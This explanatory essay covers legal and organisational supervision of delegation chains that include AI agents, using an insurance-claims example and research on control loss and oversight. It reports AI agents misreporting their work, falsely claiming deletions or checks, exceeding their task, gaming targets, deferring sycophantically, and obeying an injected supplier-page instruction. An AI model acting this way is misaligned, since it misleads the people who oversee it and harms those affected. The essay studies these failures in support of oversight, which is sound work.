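# Supervision duties in delegation chains that include AI agents

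## What a delegation chain is and who can owe a duty in it

A delegation chain is a series of people, companies or AI agents in which each passes all or part of a task to the next. In a chain made up only of people, for example, a board sets a goal, managers turn it into assignments, and staff or contractors carry them out. In the past few years, companies have begun to put AI agents at the lower end of these chains. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little step-by-step direction, and it may pass parts of its work to other AI agents. Those who pass work on have supervision duties, meaning duties to take care over how others do it. When something goes wrong, these duties help determine who must explain the failure and pay for it.

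*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) contrasts AI agents with the language models from which they developed. A language model produces content on request, whereas an AI agent takes on an open-ended goal, such as market research, then plans the work and carries it out using search engines, spreadsheets and other software, with only occasional human intervention. Chatbot users normally read an answer before acting on it, but a person who gives an agent a goal may see only the final result of a long series of actions.

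For example, an insurer has a backlog of unsettled claims. The head of claims, who reports to the board, passes the backlog to a claims manager, who passes it to a claims handler. The handler gives it to company A's orchestrating agent, an AI agent that splits a task and gives the parts to other AI agents. The orchestrating agent calls company B's document-reading agent to find out what the files contain. The results go back up the chain, the insurer refuses a valid claim, and the policyholder loses money.

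Each person, company or AI agent in a chain is a link, and a handoff occurs when a task or its result passes from one link to the next. There are five handoffs from the board down to the document-reading agent, and only the last two involve AI. Companies A and B are the developers because they built the systems, and the insurer is the deployer because it put them into use.

### Delegation as more than dividing work

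A manager who sorts a pile of files into two halves has divided a task. Giving one half to a colleague also lets the colleague make decisions, which raises the question of who will be accountable if those decisions are bad.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, build on this difference in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They define intelligent delegation, meaning delegation done well, as a sequence of decisions about allocating tasks that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, specifies roles and boundaries, makes the intent clear and establishes trust between the parties. They argue that existing methods mostly rely on simple rules for dividing work and cope badly with unexpected failures. They add that handing a trivial operation to a software routine still takes some care but is too minor to raise the same questions.

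The claims handler's handoff to the orchestrating agent is well above that minimum. The agent receives work, since it has to read files and compare them with policy terms. It also receives authority to access customer records and perhaps the system that sends letters. A program that only sorted the files by date would receive work but no authority.

Tomašev and colleagues describe delegation along several axes. Some concern the parties, either of which may be human or AI, so an AI agent can delegate to a person. Others concern the arrangement, such as how specifically the request states its objectives and how often anyone monitors progress. The largest group concerns the task, including its cost, its duration and how subjective the criteria for success are. Verifiability, reversibility and autonomy matter most for supervision.

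Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a mathematical proof or test code, so the person who delegates such work needs little trust in whoever does it. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or costly human review. In claims work, anyone can compare the date that the document-reading agent reports with the date on the form. But if the policy covers sudden leaks and excludes slow ones, deciding which kind ruined a kitchen floor may take a trained assessor and a site visit.

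Reversibility is how far the effects of an action can be undone. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and list financial trades and deleting a database among the acts that need stricter limits. The insurer can delete a draft refusal without consequence. Once the letter has gone out, the policyholder may give up the claim or borrow money for repairs, and a corrected decision six months later will not undo all of that.

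Autonomy is the freedom that the delegating side grants over how to do the work. The researchers describe a range from "atomic execution", in which an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, to open-ended delegation, in which it may break up the objective, pursue goals it sets itself along the way and choose others to help. "Report the date of loss on this form" is a narrow instruction, while "Clear these files" is open-ended. A claims handler who gives the open-ended instruction may never learn that an agent from company B took part.

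Handoffs in the same chain can differ on these axes. The document-reading agent's job may be narrow and easy to check, even though the job above it, deciding the claim, is neither. A supervisor who knows that the extracted dates are accurate still knows little about whether claims were rightly refused.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In a one-person business the same individual does the work, decides how to do it, explains it to customers and pays for mistakes. A chain pulls these apart, while everyday language keeps one word for all of them. To call the claims handler responsible for the refused claim could mean any of the following:

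- The handler had the task, and was the one who was meant to get the claim decided.
- The handler had authority over it, and could choose the method, change the result or stop the process.
- The handler has to explain it to the claims manager, an auditor or the policyholder.
- The handler is legally liable for it, so that a court could order the handler to pay compensation.

A task can pass down the chain completely, but authority normally passes only in part, since a claims manager who lets a handler decide claims can still overrule the handler. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, show how much authority is left unstated even between two people. An employer tells an assistant at three in the afternoon that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant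 pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. No instruction covers that choice, but in law the assistant has authority to make it if he or she reasonably believes, from what the employer has said and done, that the employer would want it.

In software, authority is easy to confuse with access. Kolt cites the legal scholar Tamar Frankel's observation that people who hold delegated power can always use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. An orchestrating agent with a login to the claims system may be able to send refusal letters even if the insurer wanted it only to draft them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that an agent that delegates further should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires.

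As the chain grows, more people owe explanations. The handler owes an account to the manager, the manager owes one to the head of claims, and both need information from below to give a good one. AI agents are an uncertain source of that information. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) gathers research on how AI systems report on themselves. A model's written reasoning can omit what drove its answer. In one documented case, an AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of the running session. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor who repeats an AI agent's account without checking it against the records still explains little.

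Delegating a task does not by itself transfer liability for it. Tomašev and colleagues adopt this principle for chains of AI agents, where each agent is accountable for the whole task it accepted and cannot escape by blaming a subcontractor. They also describe one agent holding the next liable under the agreement between them. This makes sense as a design for keeping track of obligations, but under present law "agent" can only be shorthand for the people and companies behind it, because no court can hold the agents themselves liable.

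### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" means different things in computer science and law. In computer science an agent is "just something that acts", a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Kolt quotes. In law an agent is one party to a relationship. The standard US definition is in section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of judge-made law that the American Law Institute published in 2006 and that courts widely treat as authoritative. As Desai and Riedl explain, agency arises under that section when one person, the principal, shows assent to another person, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. As early as 1897, the English judge Lord Herschell complained that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused" than "agent".

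Both sides of the relationship must be persons. The list of persons in section 1.04, which Kolt reproduces, covers individuals, organisations with legal capacity, governments and their bodies, and any other entity that can hold rights and incur obligations. The test is evidently the legal capacity to have rights and duties rather than being human, since companies qualify. A computer program has no such capacity. According to the official comment on the section, a program therefore cannot be a principal or an agent, and programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

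English lawyers also start from the premise that AI has no legal personhood and so cannot itself be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, reached that conclusion in a July 2026 legal statement on harm from AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consider it.

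It follows that neither AI agent in the insurance chain can owe the policyholder anything, breach a duty or pay damages. Only a human or a company can owe a duty. In law, a subagent is a person whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the principal's work, and the legal agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The document-reading agent is only a lower agent, meaning an AI agent further down the chain, even though its position resembles that of a subagent. The orchestrating agent cannot be legally responsible to anyone for what the document-reading agent does. If a human intermediary in the orchestrating agent's position would have owed a duty, either another person or a company must owe it instead, or nobody does.

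The rule has critics. Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for change, and that the Restatement's drafters cited a single article in support while omitting earlier scholars who disagreed. Matthew Scherer argues that agency law already expects legal agents to use discretion and sometimes depart from instructions, as AI agents do. Simon Chesterman's reply seems stronger. A principal is not liable for acts beyond a legal agent's authority, so giving AI that status could release its user from liability when the system is furthest out of control. A British Columbia tribunal faced a version of this problem in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Desai and Riedl recount. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives".

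Legislators could still give AI systems legal capacity, as they did for companies, but it is doubtful that this would achieve anything, because the reasons duties work on people may not apply to AI. A legal agent owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience and the disclosure of important facts, and Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot provide any of these as the law understands them. The clearest case is loyalty. A human broker may be tempted to favour someone else but still makes the decision, whereas several companies shape an AI agent before anyone uses it: one trains the model, another hosts it, and a third writes the standing instructions. The orchestrating agent in the claims department may carry priorities from company A that nobody at the insurer has seen.

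Enforcement is the other difficulty. People keep these duties partly because they stand to lose money, reputation or freedom, and an AI agent has none of these at stake. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has objected, in a passage that Kolt quotes, that programming an agent to care about its own funds would create the conflicts of interest that agency law exists to prevent. Better models will weaken some of the evidence that Cheong and colleagues bring against AI agents, which concerns reliability problems such as missed instructions and results that vary from run to run. Their point about deterrence does not depend on how capable the models are. The threat of liability can change how an AI agent behaves only by changing what the people and companies around it do.

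### Answering for another and answering for oneself

The policyholder's one fairly direct route to compensation is to sue the insurer for breach of the insurance contract. That claim does not settle which people or companies in the chain were at fault, or whether any of them owes something to the policyholder or to one another. Those questions fall under vicarious liability and the duty to supervise. Vicarious liability makes a person or company liable for another's wrong because of their relationship, even if the person or company held liable was not at fault. The duty to supervise requires a person or company to take reasonable care in choosing, instructing and overseeing those who do its work, and whoever breaches it is liable for their own fault.

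If the claims handler carelessly ignores a letter that proves the claim valid, the insurer may be vicariously liable for the handler's carelessness, however well it trained and checked its staff. If the claims manager never looked at how the handler was using the orchestrating agent, the complaint is about the manager's own conduct. The handler's decision to rely on the agent likewise raises a question about the handler's own conduct. In the Taskforce's view, because an AI tool is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for it, though an employer can be vicariously liable for a person who misuses it.

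Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the duty to supervise to a handoff that no human makes. They write that US law could treat choosing an AI agent without proper inquiry as negligent selection, much like hiring an unsuitable employee. Once that agent starts picking other AI agents for parts of the task, they think a claim of negligent supervision is more likely. On that reading, the insurer could be liable for negligent selection if it chose company A's product without proper inquiry, and for negligent supervision if it failed to oversee the orchestrating agent's call to company B, even if nobody at the insurer had heard of company B.

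## How instructions change as a task is passed down

Suppose the insurer's board wants the claims backlog gone by the end of June and wants an assessor to look at doubtful claims before anyone refuses them. The head of claims passes on both points. The claims manager, worried about the deadline, asks the handler for 40 closed files a day. The handler tells the orchestrating agent to "clear these files", and it asks the document-reading agent for the date and cause of each loss. Each person and agent did roughly what they were asked, but the rule about doubtful claims never reached the AI agents.

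This is an example of control loss, the share of the original intention that the last person or AI agent in the chain no longer carries out after several handoffs. It happens as the instructions are passed down, before there is any result to check.

### A simple model of control loss

In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson used control loss to explain why firms do not grow indefinitely. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Each extra level of management adds another person between the top of the firm and the work, and instructions can change each time they are passed on.

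Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a line. In one series, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, and a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Bartlett's observation that participants were often quite satisfied that they had passed on everything important. Williamson concluded that control loss would occur even if everyone in a firm shared the same goals. He also identified a cause unrelated to copying, which is that executives who take on more staff have no more time to instruct them, so each subordinate gets less detailed instructions.

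The simplest model assumes that every handoff loses the same share of whatever intention is left. If that share is e, then 1 − e remains after one handoff and (1 − e)² after two. After k handoffs, the share lost is:

1 − (1 − e)^k

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies this formula to chains of AI agents. With e = 0.03, about 14% of the intention is lost after five handoffs and 26% after ten. The insurance chain has five handoffs, so at that rate it would lose about a seventh of what the board wanted before the document-reading agent starts work. But the 3% is only an illustration, and at 10% per handoff the same chain would lose 41%. The book lists how such losses build up in real chains as an open question.

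### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that all parts of an instruction are lost at the same rate, but some parts survive much better than others. A deadline usually survives, while a qualification such as "unless the cause is unclear" may be lost at the first handoff. Suppose nine-tenths of an instruction always survives and the remaining tenth has a 30% chance of being lost at each handoff. The average loss at the first handoff is still 3%, but the average total loss after ten is just under 10% instead of 26%. Even this smaller loss may matter to the policyholder if the fragile tenth contains the rule about doubtful claims.

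Losses at different handoffs may also be correlated. Two AI agents built on the same model may misread a phrase in the same way, so the second misreading adds little further loss. But correlation can also increase the total loss. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a manager and a subordinate exchanging orders and reports over 100 rounds of decisions. Poor reports led to poor orders, which led to worse reports, and control collapsed in eight of the ten runs they show. The collapse appeared only after they assumed that distortion grows as messages become less realistic, so the simulation is better treated as an illustration of the risk from feedback than as a forecast.

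*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) applies a similar formula to records of AI agents working together, 53.3% of which contain some misalignment between agents. The formula, 1 − (1 − q)^h, gives the chance that at least one of h briefings goes off target, where q is the chance that a single briefing does. The paper treats its penalty for longer chains as an upper limit, partly because an AI agent with a misdirected task usually still returns something usable.

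Some handoffs correct errors made in earlier ones. Williamson assumed that this does not happen systematically. The economists Marris and Mueller objected that effective monitoring could reduce errors, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn replied that no copy can be more faithful than its original. That is true if the recipient sees only the latest message, but a claims handler can read the board's minutes or ring the head of claims.

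AI agents also do better with access to the original. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests agents that each leave notes for the next agent to take over. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When agents wrote from the full record instead, with notes still limited to 300 characters, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss in the settings where it was largest.

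The "share of intention" is the hardest part of the formula to defend, because intention has no unit of measurement. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents turned a technical product report into advertising copy over three handoffs, and an AI judge scored the change in meaning from 1 to 10. A score of 6 does not mean that 60% of the intention was missing. An advertisement should also differ from a technical report, so the score depends on which differences the judge counts.

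Damage to a document is easier to measure than damage to an instruction. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, and even the leading models corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. However, that figure measures errors in the work, which an agent can make even when it understands its instructions perfectly. The formula shows that small losses add up, but it cannot predict how much of a particular instruction will be lost.

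### How an instruction weakens

The most common cause is a request that leaves too much out. Tomašev and colleagues point out that experienced people can wrongly assume a junior knows what they know. The claims manager may think it obvious that nobody should refuse doubtful claims just to reach 40 files a day, but a new handler may not. Underspecified requests occur between people, between AI agents, and when a person instructs an AI agent. A capable AI agent may also overestimate a weaker one and give it a task that is too hard. An agent may also follow the wording of an instruction rather than its purpose. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of an agent that is told to resolve support tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

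Differences in rank discourage subordinates from asking what a request means. Aviation researchers coined the term "authority gradient" for a gap in authority, experience or ability wide enough to impede communication and cause errors, and others have since studied it in medicine. A handler on probation may see that the daily target will produce bad refusals but keep quiet.

Many AI models tend to agree with whoever instructs them, which researchers call sycophancy. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may therefore not challenge a bad request from a person or another agent. A manager can encourage an employee who fears a superior to speak up, but the fix for an AI agent probably lies in its training and standing instructions.

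People and AI agents in a chain also carry out many instructions without thinking about them. Management theorists call this range of orders the zone of indifference. Organisations depend on it, since a handler who debated every file would settle very few. In an AI agent, safety training and standing instructions set the zone. The agent complies unless a request is a clear violation, so it would carry out an instruction such as "Clear these files". If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a slightly wrong instruction can pass all the way down, with each agent acting as what Tomašev and colleagues call "an unthinking router". They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permissible but ambiguous. This would catch some errors, though an agent that queried every file would save the insurer little time.

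Safety limits, such as a ban on refusing doubtful claims without an assessor's report, can also lose their practical force as AI agents summarise them, store them and hand work on. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this "constraint drift" in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They argue that, to keep its force, a limit must be available when the agent acts and attached to the authority that the agent is using. They add that someone must be able to check the action against the limit and reconstruct afterwards why the action went ahead.

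In one example, a coding agent is told not to delete anything outside a folder called "auth". In the agent's memory, this becomes "clean up irrelevant files", which permits much of what the original instruction forbade. Permission to read a file can also turn into permission to edit it when one agent delegates to another.

Li and colleagues define constraint drift for AI systems only. Bartlett's experiments suggest that people also soften rules when they retell them, but a human handler usually has some general knowledge of the business that can help recover a missing rule. An agent lower in the chain may have only its briefing. Many AI systems also compress their record of earlier work when it grows too long, so a rule can disappear even without a handoff.

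Li and colleagues tested checks on handoffs by replaying 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Private information leaked into the final output in 27.2% of runs and into messages between agents in 68.8%. A filter on the final output cut leaks there to 2.9% but did not change the rate of leaks in messages. Checking messages and stored memory as well cut leaks inside the system to 4.6%. This is good evidence for checking handoffs but weaker evidence for constraint drift, because an agent that leaked information may have lost the rule or may have had it and failed to follow it.

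### Measurements of AI agents

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures reported by the people who delegated the work. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They developed a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure in seven groups, then used a language model to apply it to the posts. The model identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

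| Group of failures | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | The agent keeps running without making progress |
| Adherence to instructions and plans | 26.8% | The agent ignores an explicit instruction |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reports work that it has not done |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | The agent changes things outside its task |
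| Social norms | 6.8% | The agent sounds more certain than it should |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' details |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | The agent meets a target but defeats its purpose |

Three categories of failure come closest to loss of control: ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0% of the failures), departing from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%), and going beyond the task (7.5%). Together they make up about a third of the failures.

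These are shares of complaints, so they do not show how often delegation fails. The communities lean heavily towards coding, and people tend to post about what annoyed them. When the researchers described the failures to 73 experienced users, the failures those users had met most often differed from the most common ones on Reddit. For example, agents deferring to a user against the evidence made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures, but 15 of the 17 users who rated this failure had seen it, which fits the concern about sycophancy.

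The share of adherence failures fell from about 31% to 21% over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions while users gave them larger tasks. The study does not follow an instruction through several handoffs, so it cannot provide a value for e.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when the intention itself changes before the agent acts. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, uses tasks that already have a grading method, such as coding, mathematics and database queries. A simulated user sets out the task over several messages, adding some requirements and replacing or withdrawing others. The final task is the same as the original, so the two versions can be compared directly.

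The researchers tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models fully solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks when they received the final task directly, but between 18% and 26% in the hardest version of the changing conversation. Conversation length explains little of this drop. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, the average score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a long conversation without changes, and 0.469 for an equally long one with changes.

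Summarising the conversation did not reliably help, because a summary can preserve an old requirement alongside its replacement. In tests, one model scored 0.354 and 0.392 with two tools that compress the history, and 0.367 without them. Keeping an explicit list of current requirements raised the score to 0.467, and supplying the correct list raised it to 0.549.

IntentFlux tests one agent at a time, so it does not measure loss along a chain. But the agents it tested often acted on outdated requirements even though they had received every change. In a chain, if the board later drops its June deadline, the orchestrating agent may have only the handler's old instruction.

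### Narrowing authority at each handoff

If instructions weaken as a task is passed down, one precaution is to reduce authority as well. Under a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation, an agent passes on only the permissions a smaller task needs. A permission can be specific, for example allowing an agent to read certain rows of a database but not change them. Other rules can govern which permissions an agent may grant, and the system can cancel permissions along the whole chain if an agent behaves suspiciously.

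The insurer could let the orchestrating agent draft letters but not send them, and let the document-reading agent open one file at a time but not edit it. If the document-reading agent misunderstood its task, it could still return a wrong answer, but it could not alter a customer's record or refuse a claim.

An agent can still do the wrong thing within its limits. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent with a cap of 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page includes an instruction to ignore a rival's quotes, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Every order is within the cap, so they total at most 2 million rupees, but the cap doesn't convey that the company wanted supplies at a good price.

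The orchestrating agent could similarly draft a letter refusing the claim for the ruined kitchen floor before anyone has found out whether the leak was sudden or slow. Its narrower permission prevents it from sending the letter but does not restore the board's rule. A handler with 40 files to close that day may well send the letter.

Delegating agents can also narrow authority too far. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents preserve limits on their authority as they pass work on, compares two safeguards. In the first, the delegating agents narrowed authority themselves, but they could not anticipate what later steps would need and cut it far below what the user had allowed. The second checked steps against the user's original authorisation, which the system kept outside the chain. It separated necessary steps from those the user had reserved with 97.7% to 99.2% accuracy, averaged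 over the two kinds of step, and added less computation than the first.

Signing each handoff digitally does not solve the problem either, because a signed list of requirements is only as faithful as the orchestrating agent's reading of what the user wanted (*Signed but Not Safe*, 2026). The insurer would do better to keep the board's original rule where every person and agent in the chain can consult it, and to have software hold back any refusal of a doubtful claim until there is an assessor's report. Someone would still have to decide which claims count as doubtful.

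## Why errors are missed when results are passed back up

Apart from loss of control, a chain can fail because nobody catches a wrong result as it is passed back up. Suppose the document-reading agent blames the ruined kitchen floor on a slow leak, which the policy excludes, even though the same file contains a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe, which the policy covers. The orchestrating agent drafts a refusal, and the claims handler sends it. The claims manager counts the file as closed, and the head of claims tells the board that the backlog is shrinking.

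This is a silent error, one that triggers no alarm and passes the routine checks. The invoice is a warning sign, something that would lead a reasonable supervisor to investigate. The orchestrating agent, the handler and the manager could each have opened the file and found it.

### AI agents checking AI agents

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. A run is one attempt at a task, such as answering a question that takes several web searches. They wanted to know where the error behind each failure entered, whether anything in the record contradicted it, and what the agents did about it.

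Most errors entered early. In the 88 runs where positions could be compared, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run. The most common kind of error, found in 42% of runs, was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26% of runs, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a claim that it had carried out a check.

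In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had the evidence and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One agent verifying a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The orchestrating agent could likewise list the plumber's invoice among the documents in the file and still draft the refusal.

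Noticing a problem did not lead to a full repair either. An agent or a software tool flagged something wrong in 29 runs. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. A new plan typically changed the next action but left the underlying false belief in place. In the insurer's case, the orchestrating agent might notice that its letter cites the wrong clause and correct the citation, but still attribute the damage to a slow leak.

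The finding about repairs is limited because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs and traced an error that had contributed to each failure. If an agent had fully repaired the error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. For the same reason, the sample also can't be used to estimate how often AI agents catch errors in general. The 72% figure is more informative, because a run can fail without leaving any contrary evidence.

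Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, annotated the runs, and the researchers did not measure how often human annotators would agree with it. There was a partial check. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that mark 59% of the time. Even a careful annotator who knows that a run failed may find the contrary evidence more obvious than it was at the time.

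Errors also spread because agents build on one another's messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that about 92% of the agents in a layered system came to rely on a single false statement. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that scores for final answers can hide this, because a team may reach the same answer whether its agents adopted a wrong message or corrected it.

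The source of an error is also hard to find afterwards. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested automated methods of finding it on 220 failed runs. With complete records, one of the better methods identified the responsible agent 66% of the time but the decisive step only 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the background information about the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. An insurer that stores only its agents' outputs would therefore have trouble finding where the slow leak came from.

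The answer also depends on what counts as the source. Wang and colleagues look for the earliest error that led to the failure. In the insurance chain, that is the document-reading agent's report. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to the checker if it was supposed to catch the error and still could have. Their method would attribute the failure to the orchestrating agent if checking that report was its job.

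### People checking AI agents

The claims handler can open the file, ring the plumber or ask a colleague, but will only do so if something about the refusal seems doubtful. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how people review an AI agent's work when nothing seems wrong.

In one study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each worked on six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed an automatic check and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, the code contained a silent error, meaning that it broke one of the requirements or failed in an unusual case but still passed the automatic checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

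Participants fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks (79%), they handed over the faulty code and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings were almost as high for faulty code as for code they had fixed, so a claims manager would learn little by asking the handler, "Are you sure?" Time spent was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, although part of that difference may be the time it takes to make a repair.

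Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The task mattered more than skill, with success ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to plant.

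Few of the failures came from people who did not check at all. The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check:

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The participant did more than run the automatic checks | 65 |
| The participant tested something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The test produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| The participant recognised the error | 30 |
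| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways. The biggest drop came between running any check and running one that could reveal the error. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the tasks, participants stopped at general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the same agent to check its own work. In another five, they produced evidence of the error but did not see what it meant.

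A claims handler could confirm the policy number, the date of loss and the customer's name, and feel they had reviewed the file thoroughly, without comparing the reported cause of the damage with the invoice.

People fixed more silent errors after they had seen the agent fail. Participants learned their results after the first three tasks, and the share they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of that, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. The effect of a visible failure also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is weak evidence at most. If the pattern holds in claims work, a handler who has just approved twenty correct letters would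 be poorly prepared to catch an error in the next one.

The artificial setting could have skewed the results in either direction. Some participants said they checked less because nothing was at stake, so a handler whose decision could leave a family without a kitchen might take more care. But a handler with 40 files to close has far less than eleven minutes for each, and might check less.

Showing an agent's work more clearly might help people catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by Microsoft Research staff, tested this in three studies. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that shows its steps as it works.

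In the first study, participants used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts had the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and had estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right figure.

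The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the displays. Several participants explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process look reasonable even when one of the steps went wrong.

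For the third study, the researchers combined the most successful features in a new interface. It listed requirements and assumptions, marked whether the agent had met each requirement, and linked each one to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged finished answers with both the old and new interfaces. Accuracy was 72.9% with the old interface and 77.1% with the new one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The researchers found no meaningful effect on accuracy, though the study was too small to rule out a real improvement or decline. Participants who spotted a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 with the old one.

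When participants accepted a wrong answer, however, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.64 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside requirements raised confidence. They based these marks on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly recorded as met also received one. A green mark beside "cause of loss verified" in the claims system would give the handler one more reason not to open the invoice.

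### People checking other people

Once the handler has approved the refusal, the claims manager is reviewing a colleague's decision as well as an AI agent's output. Hospitals have long relied on this kind of review. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, on the theory that the second will catch what the first missed.

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues sent observers to nine wards of a children's hospital. They watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients and compared what they saw with the medical records. The paper distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which one nurse shares information that may influence the other, for example by saying "That's 5 millilitres, can you check it?"

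The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent and 3,296 (92.5%) were primed. The researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors for these doses. The odds ratio was 0.89 (plausible range 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 means fewer errors with a double-check. The result is therefore consistent with either a useful reduction in errors or a small increase.

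Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for 416 of them. Errors were less likely after a double-check (odds ratio 0.71, range 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses who choose to check may pay closer attention than nurses who have to, but they may also have more time or choose different doses to check. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. There were also only 36 truly independent checks, too few to judge their effect.

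Simulations show in more detail how a check can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the double-check caught none of the 29 errors in ordering or preparing a medicine that it could still have caught. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, another simulation, staff carried out a median of one of the seven items on a double-check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the research, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking.

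Double-checking has some value. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That is nearly 30% fewer errors, although the researchers who ran the comparison doubted that the difference was large enough to matter clinically.

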